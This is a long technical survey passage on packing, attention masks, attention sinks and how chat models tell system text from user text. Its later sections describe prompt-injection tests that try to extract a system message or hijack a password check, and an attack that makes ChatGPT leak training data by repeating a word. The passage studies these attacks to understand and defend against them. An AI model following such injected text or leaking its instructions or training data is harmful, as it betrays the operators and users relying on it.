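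The researchers conclude that packing does no harm, which contradicts an earlier report from Hugging Face. They believe the earlier setup split long examples, whereas their training library packs only whole ones. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with greedy packing scoring higher than random packing on IFEval.

### A mask that separates turns

A document mask helps only if the software finds the right boundaries. *Compass-v3* (Maria, 2025), a report on a 245-billion-parameter model for the shopping company Shopee, describes a setup that put them in the wrong place. The developers fine-tuned with Megatron-LM, a framework designed for pretraining, which treats each end-of-sequence token as a boundary and prevents later tokens from attending to anything before it. In the chat data, that token typically separated turns within a conversation, so later turns could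 not attend to earlier ones.

Suppose that an end-of-sequence token replaces every end-of-turn token in the two-conversation pack from the first section. The software finds three of these tokens in the second conversation and splits it into three blocks: the beginning-of-text token and system message, the user's message, and the reply. The assistant tag before "Bonjour" is now the first token in its block, so it can attend only to itself.

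| Attention | Tokens visible from the assistant tag | Messages visible |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 22 | Both system messages, both user messages and the first reply |
| Correct document mask | 10 | "Use French" and "Say hello" |
| Mask that breaks at every turn | 1 | None |

The assistant tag before "Lima" is equally isolated. With rotary positions, the model receives the same information at both tags, so it must make the same prediction. Its lowest possible average loss on the two words is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which it reaches by giving "Lima" and "Bonjour" a probability of one half each. On a real dataset, it would learn how replies usually begin, but training would not reward it for using the question or the system message.

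Maria doesn't specify whether the token came after every message or only after each question-and-answer pair. In the second case, the mask wouldn't harm either reply in the example, but it would harm replies to follow-up questions. If the second user then wrote "Say goodbye", the model would learn to reply "Au revoir" without seeing "Use French".

The developers fixed the problem by adding a separate end-of-turn token. When that token separates turns and the end-of-sequence token appears only at the end of each conversation, the assistant tag before "Bonjour" has its 10 visible tokens again. Any chat format that ends each message with an end-of-sequence token, as Zephyr's does, would cause the same error in software that builds its mask this way.

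Maria gives no scores from before and after the fix, so the size of the harm is unknown. A pretrained model can already use earlier text and might keep much of that ability through a faulty fine-tuning run. The error could also be easy to miss, because the loss would still fall as the model learned to continue each reply from the words already in that reply.

Some developers hide earlier turns on purpose. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, trained a model that answers questions about images, often several about the same image. Half of the time, they prevented each question and answer from attending to the previous ones. For tasks such as counting and locating objects, they did so 70% of the time, because an earlier answer could reveal a later one. Hiding earlier turns every time brought no consistent benefit, and they wanted to train the model to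 reason over several turns. These questions are mostly independent of each other, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hiding a system message.

### Cuts in the middle of a turn

Even with the right mask, a cut can separate a message from its role tag. If the window in the example held 22 tokens, the first pack would end with the second assistant tag and the next would open with "Bonjour", with nothing to mark that word as the assistant's. The model can't learn to predict the first token of a pack, so it would learn only to end the turn after "Bonjour". With a longer reply, it would learn to write the rest of an assistant's message with no role tag, question or system message in view.

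The result depends on whether the software sets the loss mask before or after cutting. If it sets the mask before, the rest of the reply remains a training target. If it sets the mask afterwards by searching for assistant tags, it won't find one for this text and should leave it out of the loss. The cut then wastes data but doesn't train the model to write untagged replies.

If the cut falls in a user's message, the next pack opens with untagged text, followed by an assistant tag and a reply. The model then learns to answer text that isn't marked as the user's. Both kinds of cut could encourage the model to infer who is speaking from style, content or position, although no one has measured this.

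The Compass-v3 developers avoid these cuts by padding the end of a pack when the next conversation doesn't fit. Maria notes that incomplete examples are common in pretraining, but in fine-tuning they cause problems because of the special tokens and may lead to meaningless, truncated outputs.

Other projects still allow conversations to be cut. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes joining all its fine-tuning examples into one stream, with one end-of-sequence token after each, and sampling windows of 8,192 tokens. Unless the sampling follows the boundaries between examples, many windows will start partway through an example. Because the model is a diffusion model and tokens can be hidden anywhere in the window, it also learns to predict the user's words.

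When a conversation is longer than the window, developers must either discard the excess or split it into a second piece. Hugging Face's training library TRL has an option for splitting, which mariosasko (2026) rewrote for speed in *35% faster packing + rename bfd-requeue to bfd_split*. Splitting preserves the excess tokens, but the second piece can begin without a role tag or the system message.

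### Learning where a reply ends

A chat model has to produce an end token when its reply is complete. Otherwise it keeps generating text, and the user's next turn is a likely continuation because that is what follows a reply in a chat format. For fine-tuning to teach the model to stop, the end token must be a training target, as it is after "Lima" and "Bonjour" in the example.

Reusing one token for several purposes can interfere with this. Suh and colleagues, who trained a model to simulate users, separated the conversations in a pack with the model's padding token. Pipelines usually exclude padding from the loss, so the model might never be trained to predict this separator. They created another token to mark the user leaving, gave it the same initial embedding vector as the end-of-sequence token, and added it as a final user turn in every conversation.

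In *Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked the base version of LLaDA why the sky changes colour. LLaDA is a diffusion model that fills in a text of fixed length. It kept generating text after it had answered, and its output included the words "You are a helpful assistant", a stock system message.

LLaDA's fine-tuned version had the opposite problem. Without extra restrictions on decoding order, it filled the end of the text with end-of-sequence tokens first, then worked backwards until no room remained for an answer. The padding used in training may be the cause. According to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, earlier projects of this kind padded short replies with end-of-sequence tokens to match the longest in the batch.

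Yang and colleagues used unmasked packing to teach the model where to stop. They packed randomly chosen conversations into sequences of 8,192 tokens, with an end-of-sequence token after each conversation, and always hid that token so the model had to predict it. They argue that seeing unrelated text on either side of the token teaches the model what it means. The resulting model could stop by itself and scored about as well as LLaDA's fine-tuned version, with 77.4 on GSM8K against 77.5. They did not test the packing separately from always hiding the token.

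Their argument doesn't carry over to next-token models. A diffusion model can attend to later text, so the start of an unrelated conversation can reveal that the previous one has ended. A next-token model predicts the end token from earlier text alone, so leaving attention open between conversations doesn't help it predict when to stop.

Developers who add new markers to a chat format have to teach the model what those markers mean. Shapourian and colleagues introduced a new chat template while training on 30 million examples, well before instruction tuning. They later added tokens that mark objects and their locations in an image, and trained only the model's embeddings for this step, using 2.4 billion tokens.

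Adding tokens can damage existing ones. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports an attempt to freeze the old embeddings while training 32,000 new ones. The optimiser's weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights, still moved the old embeddings by about 4%, enough to bring the model close to random guessing on a common-sense test. Restoring the old values after every update fixed the problem. Role tags and boundary tokens have embeddings in the same table, so a similar error could affect them too.

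### Leaks that bypass the attention mask

A document mask controls attention, but some newer architectures also pass information between tokens in other ways. A convolution, for example, combines each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. If it covers four tokens, then at the start of the second conversation in the example, it would mix the beginning-of-text token, the system tag and "Use" with tokens from the end of the first conversation. The system tag's vector would then include some information from "Lima".

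The leak covers only a few tokens at first, but attention can spread it. Every later token in the second conversation can attend to that system tag, and the mask isn't meant to prevent this. *MaBERT* (2026) describes a similar effect with padding, where convolutions disturb the tokens at the edge of a text and attention layers may then spread the disturbance through the rest.

ZAYA1-VL has convolutions inside its attention layers. Shapourian and colleagues put padding before each example in a pack so that the convolutions pick up padding instead of the previous example. When they hide earlier questions about an image, they put copies of the last few image tokens in the padding before the next question. The convolutions then receive the same input as they would if the question had directly followed the image.

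They also kept the image tokens from attending to the questions. Otherwise, information could have passed from one question to the image tokens and from there to another question, even with the direct connection between questions blocked.

Recurrent layers could carry information much further. These layers keep a running state, which they update at every token. *PackMamba* (2024), a paper on efficient training for a family of recurrent models called Mamba, gives the update as

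$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ is the state after it, and $\bar{A}$ sets how much of the previous state remains. If $\bar{A}$ were always 0.9, 35% of the state left by the first conversation would still be present at the assistant tag before "Bonjour", ten tokens into the second ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), regardless of any attention mask.

In Mamba models, $\bar{A}$ depends on the input. The original paper, *Mamba* (2023), points out that this lets the model reset its state at the boundary between packed documents. But the model has to learn to do so, just as a model with open attention has to learn to ignore earlier documents. *PackMamba* instead sets $\bar{A}$ to zero at each boundary, which erases the old state. It also prevents the model's convolutions from crossing the boundaries.

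Training software doesn't always include such a reset. Qwen3.5 combines standard attention with a recurrent form called linear attention. *Padding-Free Training*, part of the documentation for the Twinkle training library, warns that the model's standard code does not reset the linear-attention state between packed sequences. Twinkle applies a patch that gives these layers the position where each sequence begins. NVIDIA's documentation for its own version of a Qwen3.5 layer describes the same problem and a similar fix.

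A related model, Qwen3-Next, had the problem in its convolutions. NanoCode012 (2026), in a fix for the training library Axolotl, explained that it had fallen back on a general-purpose convolution that ignores the boundaries in a pack. In the discussion of the fix, this is described as possibly "a tiny leak". None of these projects reports how much the leaks changed a model's behaviour. An engineer could easily overlook such leaks, since the attention mask would be correct and training would otherwise run normally.

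### Masked and unmasked packing in 2026

Projects in 2026 still differ on whether to separate packed conversations. Suh and colleagues packed whole conversations into sequences of 16,384 tokens and let tokens attend across conversation boundaries. They describe a document mask as a viable alternative but don't compare the two. They trained the model to predict the user's words, so for every conversation after the first in a pack, it learned to write a new user's opening message with another user's conversation still in its context. It could have picked up topics or habits of phrasing from the earlier user, although this would do little to improve its predictions when the conversations were unrelated.

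*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes much longer packs that keep the boundaries between conversations. But the model is a hybrid with 23 Mamba layers and only 6 attention layers, so an attention mask alone can't keep the conversations apart. It also uses no position IDs, so restarting the numbering can't mark a boundary. The paper's account of packing doesn't explain how the Mamba layers reset their state. Without a reset, those layers could carry information from one conversation into the next throughout the pack.

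## The first token, boundary tokens and the idea of a reset

Software can erase a recurrent layer's state at a boundary. Standard attention keeps no such state, but a model trained with unmasked packing might learn to disregard everything before a boundary token, which would have an equivalent effect. Researchers studying leaks of training data proposed this in 2023. Judging the idea requires some knowledge of attention sinks, because the token that marks a boundary is often also the first token in a sequence.

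### Why the first token becomes a sink

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model puts almost 80% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token in a typical prompt. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head separately computes a weighted average of the visible tokens' value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes on. The weights must add up to one even when no token is useful, so a head needs a token that can take a large weight with little effect on the output.

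The beginning token can serve this purpose if its value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues found that its value vector was the smallest of all in one head of Gemma 7B. That head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning token, and doing so changes almost nothing. They argue that sinks stop token representations from blending together. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the beginning token.

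Researchers disagree about the purpose of sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a rival view in which the model uses the sink as a staging area to store information for later. It is also unclear whether models need sinks. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that training went faster when they suppressed sinks. But in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) made sinks form earlier and also improved on standard training.

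There is more agreement on why the first token becomes the sink. Under causal attention it can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while every later token gets a mixture. Mixing vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. Peng and colleagues model this by giving every value vector a length of 1 and every pair an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$. If a token puts weight $p_i$ on visible token $i$, the expected squared length of its output is

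$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its result is 1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens gets 0.55. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, run without a beginning token, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 eight places later and 0.59 after 64 places. The next layers detect this difference and, in only two blocks, turn the first token's vector into a very long one that points in almost the same direction whatever the word. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the first token already stands out before training, when the model's weights are still random.

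Experiments on trained models support this explanation. In Llama 2 7B, the token at position 10 became a new sink when Li and colleagues stopped it from attending to anything earlier. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in five models. In four of them, 47–84% of heads then gave it more than 30% of their attention on average, compared with under 1% before. In the fifth, Mistral 7B, only 15% did. Changing the first token's position number made little difference in most of the models.

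A document mask makes the same change at the start of every document. In the two-conversation pack from the first section, the second beginning-of-text token can attend only to itself, so it should become a sink for the second conversation. Without the mask, only the first token of the pack is restricted to itself. The prediction about the second sink is an inference, because these experiments altered attention in trained models and did not vary packing.

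A beginning token can also attract attention because of its identity. Kiya and colleagues moved it to the 16th position in three models that normally start with one, and 43–76% of heads still used it as a sink. But *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed token at a chosen position during pretraining and found that it became the sink only within about the first 16 tokens. When it was placed later, the first token was the sink instead. In an unmasked pack, a boundary token may come thousands of tokens after the start, so tokens in later documents may keep using the pack's first token as a sink, even though it belongs to an unrelated document.

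### Packing with and without a beginning token

Barbero and colleagues tested how packing affects sinks by pretraining models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in windows of 2,048. They measured the share of heads with a sink at the first token:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a^{h}_{j} > 0.3\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of heads in the whole model, $T$ is the length of the text, and $a^{h}_{j}$ is the attention that token $j$ gives to the first token in head $h$. The bold 1 is a function that equals one when the condition is true and zero otherwise.

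Some models had only an end token after each document, while one had both a beginning and an end token for each. Others had a fixed beginning token at the start of every window. Every token in the window could attend to this fixed token, even under a document mask.

| Attention in training | Tokens in training | Beginning token at test time | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | End only | Yes | 65.10% | 2.69 |
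| No mask | End only | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| No mask | Fixed beginning, end | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| No mask | Fixed beginning, end | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document mask | End only | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document mask | Beginning and end | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Document mask | Beginning and end | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Document mask | Fixed beginning, end | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Document mask | Fixed beginning, end | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

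In the first row, the end token doubled as the beginning token. Every packing method produced sinks, as long as the model ran in the format it was trained on. The lowest rate, 28%, came from a document mask with no beginning token. The mask may have lowered the rate by shortening the context. In a separate experiment, models trained with 128-token windows had almost no sinks, and models trained with longer windows had many more.

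Removing a fixed beginning token eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means that the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. These models had never processed a window without that token.

The masked model with a beginning token before each document performed almost as well when the token was missing. A likely explanation, which Barbero and colleagues do not discuss, is that they cut the joined documents at fixed intervals, so many windows would have started partway through a document and given the model practice without the token. Cutting documents this way does harm in other ways, but it may have made this model more robust to a missing token.

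Losing a sink doesn't always raise a model's loss. When Peng and colleagues removed the beginning token from Mistral 7B, the sink rate fell from 87% to 2%, yet the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. When they removed it from Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell only from 94% to 89%, with almost all of the drop in the first two layers, but the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can't attend to the first one once the text is long enough.

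*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that Gemma-type models perform substantially worse without the beginning token. The training framework could have split documents across sequences and left some sequences without this token, so the developers packed the data themselves. They divided long documents at sentences, paragraphs or sections and filled the leftover space with end tokens.

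The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a beginning token also gives the model something from which to predict a document's first real token. This role may interfere with the token's use as a sink, since a good sink carries little information. One method Peng and colleagues used to speed up sink formation was to drop this prediction from the loss. A choice about the loss mask can therefore affect attention throughout the model.

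### The reset hypothesis

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much training text outsiders can recover from a model in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They found that getting ChatGPT to repeat one word many times could make it abandon the task and write unrelated text, a small part of which was copied exactly from its pretraining data. They speculated about several possible reasons, including packing.

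Nasr and colleagues suggested that training on packs of unrelated documents teaches a model to "reset" at the end-of-text token and ignore everything before it. If the token appeared mid-chat, the model might ignore the conversation and write as though it were starting a new document. OpenAI prevents users from inserting the token, but Nasr and colleagues suspected that repeating a word has a similar effect.

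They tested this on LLaMA 7B, an open model that also stops repeating a token after many repetitions, although it did not reproduce training text. They gave it long runs of a single token and examined the query vectors in the last layer, which help determine where the model attends. As the run went on, these vectors quickly became similar to the beginning token's, which did not happen in ordinary text. They argued that the model would therefore predict similar next tokens after a long run and after the beginning token.

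The result supports the claim that repetition imitates a special token, but it provides little evidence about whether the model learned to reset from packing. LLaMA's beginning token is normally the first token in the sequence, so the repeated word may have resembled a first token rather than a document boundary. The study didn't compare models trained with different packing or masking. As Nasr and colleagues note, no publication describes how OpenAI built the version of ChatGPT they tested.

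They also reported that the failure occurred only with single-token words. A related OpenAI model could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times without trouble, and they could not explain the difference.

### How a repeated word comes to resemble a first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to the mechanism that creates sinks. In Llama 2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the one they are processing. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from that of later tokens. A few neurons in a later layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the token's vector, which attract attention in the layers that follow.

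The first attention layer therefore detects whether a token has anything different to attend to, which is not quite the same as detecting the first position. In a long run of one repeated word, nearly all the visible value vectors are identical, so their average is almost that same vector, and the output is close to what the word would produce alone.

Text before the run still has some influence, but its share of attention shrinks. If ten other tokens come first and all tokens receive equal attention, those ten get half of the attention after ten repetitions and 1% after 990. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of repetitions grows, the last token's representation approaches the one it would have with no other text. The proof covers rotary positions, which affect how strongly tokens attend to one another but leave the value vectors unchanged.

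This may also explain the puzzling result for longer words. Repeating a two-token word mixes two different value vectors, so the output does not converge to what either token would produce alone. Nasr and colleagues did not have this explanation, and it is still an inference from the mechanism.

Switching off the responsible neurons greatly reduced the large values on both the beginning token and the repeated words. Yona and colleagues also found that overriding one neuron's output for every token after the first prevented the failure and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points. Kiya and colleagues provide further evidence from text made of one repeated token. In Llama 3.2 3B, very large values appeared at every position, but inserting a different token made them subside at the positions after it. This pattern was consistent in three of five models, and weaker and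 less consistent in the other two.

The account has gaps. Repeating some words does not create sinks, and the exact behaviour of the first attention layer appears to be specific to Llama 2. Yona and colleagues also say they cannot explain why the failure leads a model to reproduce training text.

The two accounts address different steps, so they don't directly conflict. Yona and colleagues explain how a repeated word comes to look like a first token, while Nasr and colleagues suggest what a model has learned to do when it reaches a boundary. But the later work by Yona and colleagues weakens the case for packing as the cause. The resemblance follows from causal attention, so it should appear even in a model that never trained on packed text. It also appeared in Llama 3, which Meta trained with a document mask, although it took several times as many repetitions as in the other models.

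The next step may not require a learned reset either. A model pretrained with beginning tokens learns to write the opening of a document when that token is its only context. If a long run of one word produces a similar internal state and also leaves the earlier text with little influence, the model could start a new document without having learned to ignore an old one. No one appears to have tested this by comparing models trained with and without document masking.

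### When a model could learn to reset

To learn that a boundary token cancels earlier text, a model needs training examples in which it predicts what follows the token while unrelated earlier text is still in context. A document mask removes these examples, except possibly at the boundary itself. The end token of the first document can attend to that document, and the next token in the pack is the opening token of the second. Unless the loss mask excludes this opening token, the model learns to predict it with the first document in context.

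| Training set-up | Visible when predicting the second document's first token | Visible when predicting its later tokens | Can training teach a reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | First document and boundary token | First document, boundary token and second document so far | Yes |
| Document mask, first token in the loss | First document and its end token | Second document so far | For one token only |
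| Document mask, first token excluded | No prediction | Second document so far | No |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the last of these arrangements, and *Voltic* (2026), a paper on recurrent memory, also excludes the targets at the start of documents. Even when developers keep such a target, the model may learn very little from it. If every document opens with the same beginning token, the model only has to learn that this token follows an end token.

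A model therefore needs a substantial amount of unmasked packing to learn a reset. Many models have trained this way, including those in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Freeburg found that Olmo 3's released scripts set no masking option for the main stages of pretraining and turn on the document mask only for the long-context stage. Models like these could have learned to reset, but Beam could not have learned it during pretraining.

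A model that could learn a clean reset doesn't necessarily learn one. Even after a separator, Zhao and colleagues' unmasked models still gave 45–52% of their attention to an unrelated document. Some of that attention may have gone to a sink, in which case little information would have crossed the boundary if sinks are merely a harmless place to put attention, but more could have if they are a staging area for information.

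A model also doesn't need to learn a reset to ignore unrelated text. In Zhao and colleagues' newline test, their masked model gave such text the least attention, perhaps by relying on the difference in content. That cue is usually missing at a boundary between speakers in a chat, because the subject stays the same.

For diffusion models, *UltraLLaDA* (2025) treats a document mask and an end-of-document token as alternative ways to prevent interference between packed documents. It reports good long-context results with this kind of training, which suggests that a visible marker can partly replace a mask. But the method also changed the position encoding, so this is weak evidence, especially about next-token models.

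### One token for documents and conversations

If a model does learn to reset, the effect on roles depends on where boundary tokens appear in the chat format. The model cards for *OLMo 2 1124 13B SFT* and *OLMo 2 1124 7B DPO*, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), give a chat template that starts with the end-of-text token, before the first user tag. On the 13-billion-parameter model's card, this token also follows the assistant's reply. The same token can therefore mark a boundary between documents, the start of a conversation and the end of a reply.

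Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that developers typically introduce chat templates and their special tokens only after pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach the model what the role tags mean, but by then the model may already associate the end-of-text token with a change of document.

At the start of a conversation, the token's old meaning is helpful, because the model should ignore anything earlier in the pack. But if a longer chat repeated the token after every reply, that meaning would conflict with the need to keep following the system message. Fine-tuning on long conversations could teach the model to treat the token differently when a role tag comes next, but no one appears to have measured how well this works.

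Ai2 omits the opening token from some models. It attributes the omission in *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* and *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* to "a minor change in configuration". Olmo 3's template, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, also starts with a role tag, and it puts the end-of-text token after the reply.

Without an opening token, the conversation starts with the first token of a role tag, and that token would probably become the attention sink. The vector at that position points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is, so it might retain less information about the role. The damage could be small, because the rest of the tag and the message itself also indicate who is speaking. A better test than comparing OLMo 2 models of different sizes would be to fine-tune the same base model twice, with and without the opening token, and measure role separation in each version.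 The size comparison would not settle the question, because size also affects sinks.

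## Why text near the start is treated as the system prompt

A model can recognise the start of its context without a role tag, because the first token can attend only to itself and usually becomes an attention sink. System messages normally appear there, so a model could learn to treat whatever comes first as authoritative and rely little on role tags. One study found signs of this in models' responses, and another in a model's internal states. Neither examined packing, but packing and masking determine which text comes first during training.

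### Harmless training data, hostile tests

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues asked whether fine-tuned models use role tags or only recognise familiar attacks. Attacks usually appear only in the user's message in both training and testing, so a model that has memorised what attacks look like can score as well as one that uses the tags. To distinguish the two, they trained models on harmless examples and used attacks only for testing.

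They also treated all system text as instructions and all user text as data. If users could give legitimate instructions, a failure might mean that the model had confused the roles, or only that it had missed a conflict between the system's instructions and the user's.

The training set had about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user inputs that could be read as either data or instructions. In one example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user enters "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical". Wang and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adjusting only its query and key vectors, which determine where the model attends.

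In the test, the system message told the model to check for a password. Three sets of attacks tried to extract the system message, and a fourth tried to make the model reply "Access Granted". The table gives the share of attacks that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
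| First training set | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With swapped examples added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The first training set helped a lot, but some easy attacks still worked. In one, the user asked the model to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and, if it was correct, to output only that sentence. The model did so and ignored the password check. Grammar checking resembled the tasks given in system messages during training.

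Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The replies hardly changed, so the model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task regardless of which message contained them. To remove this shortcut, they added swapped examples to the training data, which produced the scores in the last row.

### Distance from the beginning

Swapping the contents left position as a cue, because the system message still came first in every example. Wang and colleagues tested this cue by adding general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before or after the key instruction in the system message. The model became much more vulnerable to attack when the sentences came before the instruction, but adding them after it had a fairly small effect.

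The researchers used an attack meant to make the model begin its reply with a particular word, such as "apple", when the system message calls for "Yes" or "No". With no extra sentences inserted, the model resisted every attack. The first insertions cut the share of attacks it resisted to below 50%, and further sentences lowered it gradually.

The meaning of the added sentences might distract the model wherever they appear, so Wang and colleagues also inserted tokens with almost no meaning, such as line breaks, before the key instruction. In another test, they left the text unchanged and increased the position IDs of the key instruction, so that it appeared further from the initial tokens. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the key instruction as an instruction as the distance grew. They concluded that the model gave special authority only to the text nearest the beginning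 and gave the key instruction the same authority as the user's text.

The position-ID test is weaker evidence than the other two because unfamiliar distances can disrupt a model even when a task involves no roles. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested 33 base models on tasks such as copying words and adding numbers. In one test, the first part of the prompt kept its position IDs and the rest received higher ones, leaving a gap between them. A gap of 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 44 percentage points, and nearly every combination of rotary model and gap size showed a significant change. Inserting sentences or empty tokens leaves no such gap in the numbering.

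Training on examples with general sentences before the key instruction reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues doubted such fixes would be enough, since a model could always learn another shortcut. They suggested role tags are too weak a signal. Pretrained models are good at marking the first tokens, perhaps because of attention sinks, but they have seen few role tags in pretraining data.

### A gap between system and user

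Their remedy was to leave a gap in the position IDs between the system message and the user's text. If the last system token has position $k$ and the gap is $d$, the first user token has position $k + 1 + d$. Positions still increase by one within each part.

In the second conversation of the example pack, the system message and its markers occupy positions 0 to 4 when numbering restarts. Adding a gap of 256 after them moves the user tag from position 5 to 261. "Hello" is still two places before the assistant tag, but "French" is now 262 places before it instead of six.

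Wang and colleagues tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and used the validation loss to choose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma has no system role, so they added one to its chat template. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the role tags' token embeddings to strengthen the tags as delimiters. All the models in this table used the first training set.

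| Attack set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, stronger delimiters | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, stronger delimiters | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

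Stronger delimiters raised scores by at most five points. The gap raised the extraction scores by 29 points for Llama and 22 for Gemma. However, it lowered one Llama score by five points, and most hijacking attacks on Llama still worked.

These results mainly concern the task-type shortcut. To test the position shortcut, Wang and colleagues trained on the set with swapped examples and again put general sentences before the key instruction. On every attack set, both gap sizes did better than the alternatives, which included training with inserted sentences. The gap had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's accuracy at checking ordinary passwords was 98% after standard fine-tuning and 96–97% with a gap, and Gemma scored 100% either way.

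Wang and colleagues describe the gap as a way to give each token a signature of its role. Both models use rotary positions, so this signature must come from distances between tokens. With the gap, every user token is more than 256 or 512 places from the nearest system token, whereas without it the two can be adjacent.

Packing software could accidentally remove the gap. If it assigns position IDs by counting up from zero in each conversation, the user tag in the example goes back to position 5. To keep the gap, the software has to number the conversation with the gap included and then shift all its position IDs by the same amount.

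### A system message at token 100

Ye and colleagues looked for the position shortcut inside gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They used role probes, which are classifiers that estimate from the model's internal states which role it assigns to a token. "Systemness" is the probability a probe gives to the system role.

Researchers took 200 real conversations, removed all the role tags and shuffled the turns. They inserted the model's standard system message, with its correct tags, at token 100. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, Systemness should have jumped at that point.

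Systemness stayed at about 5% there, close to its level in the untagged text just before. Untagged text from ordinary conversations had a Systemness of nearly 100% at the beginning, and this fell almost steadily with position. When the system message was in its usual place at the start, Systemness also fell quickly with distance. The probes had not learned this pattern from their training data, which placed the same text at the same positions under every tag.

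Ye and colleagues also tested whether the probes could predict which instruction the model would follow when the system and user messages conflicted. Across 160 such prompts, the ratio of Systemness to "Userness", the same measure for the user role, predicted this with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the number of tokens instead gave a score of only 0.59, so the probes had detected something beyond the length of the text.

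The position test covers only one model, and Ye and colleagues note that system-prompt training differs greatly between models. The test also put the system message in an unusual place. If gpt-oss-20b's training data had system messages only at the start, training would have done little to teach it how to treat one that comes after 100 tokens of other text.

Tests of other models suggest that position matters but is not the only factor. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave models two conflicting lines, one from the user and one from a memory note, in 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When both lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either one. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was only 23–63%, and models followed the later message more often in 16 of the 26 combinations. For gpt-oss models, the split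 was nearly even, at about 53%. Simply following the earliest text would not produce this difference, so message boundaries must have some effect.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested whether models internally separate their own messages from other text only because of the positions of tokens in the chat template. Matching the positions barely changed the distance between the words for the roles in the models' internal representations.

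*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) placed a block of 160 rules near the start of the prompt, in either the system message or the user's message. Putting the rules in the user's message worked better for two of five models, by 5.1 and 6.6 percentage points, and worse for two others, by 1.8 and 8.7. The fifth showed no clear difference. If position mattered more than role, changing the role without moving the text would have a small effect, as it did here. But nothing in the prompts contradicted the rules, so the models did not have to choose between a system instruction and a user's.

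### Position IDs and masks

The choices about packing affect this cue to very different degrees. Rotary encoding rotates each token's query vector $q$ and key vector $k$ by angles proportional to its position ID. Write $R(p)$ for the rotation at position $p$. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is

$$\ell_{ij} = \big(R(p_i)\,q_i\big)^{\top} R(p_j)\,k_j = q_i^{\top} R(p_j - p_i)\,k_j$$

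Adding the same number $\Delta$ to both position IDs changes nothing, because $(p_j + \Delta) - (p_i + \Delta) = p_j - p_i$.

The model converts the scores into attention weights by comparing each one with the scores of all the tokens that $i$ can attend to:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \in V(i)} e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

Here $V(i)$ is the set of visible tokens. The mask determines this set, and position IDs affect only the scores.

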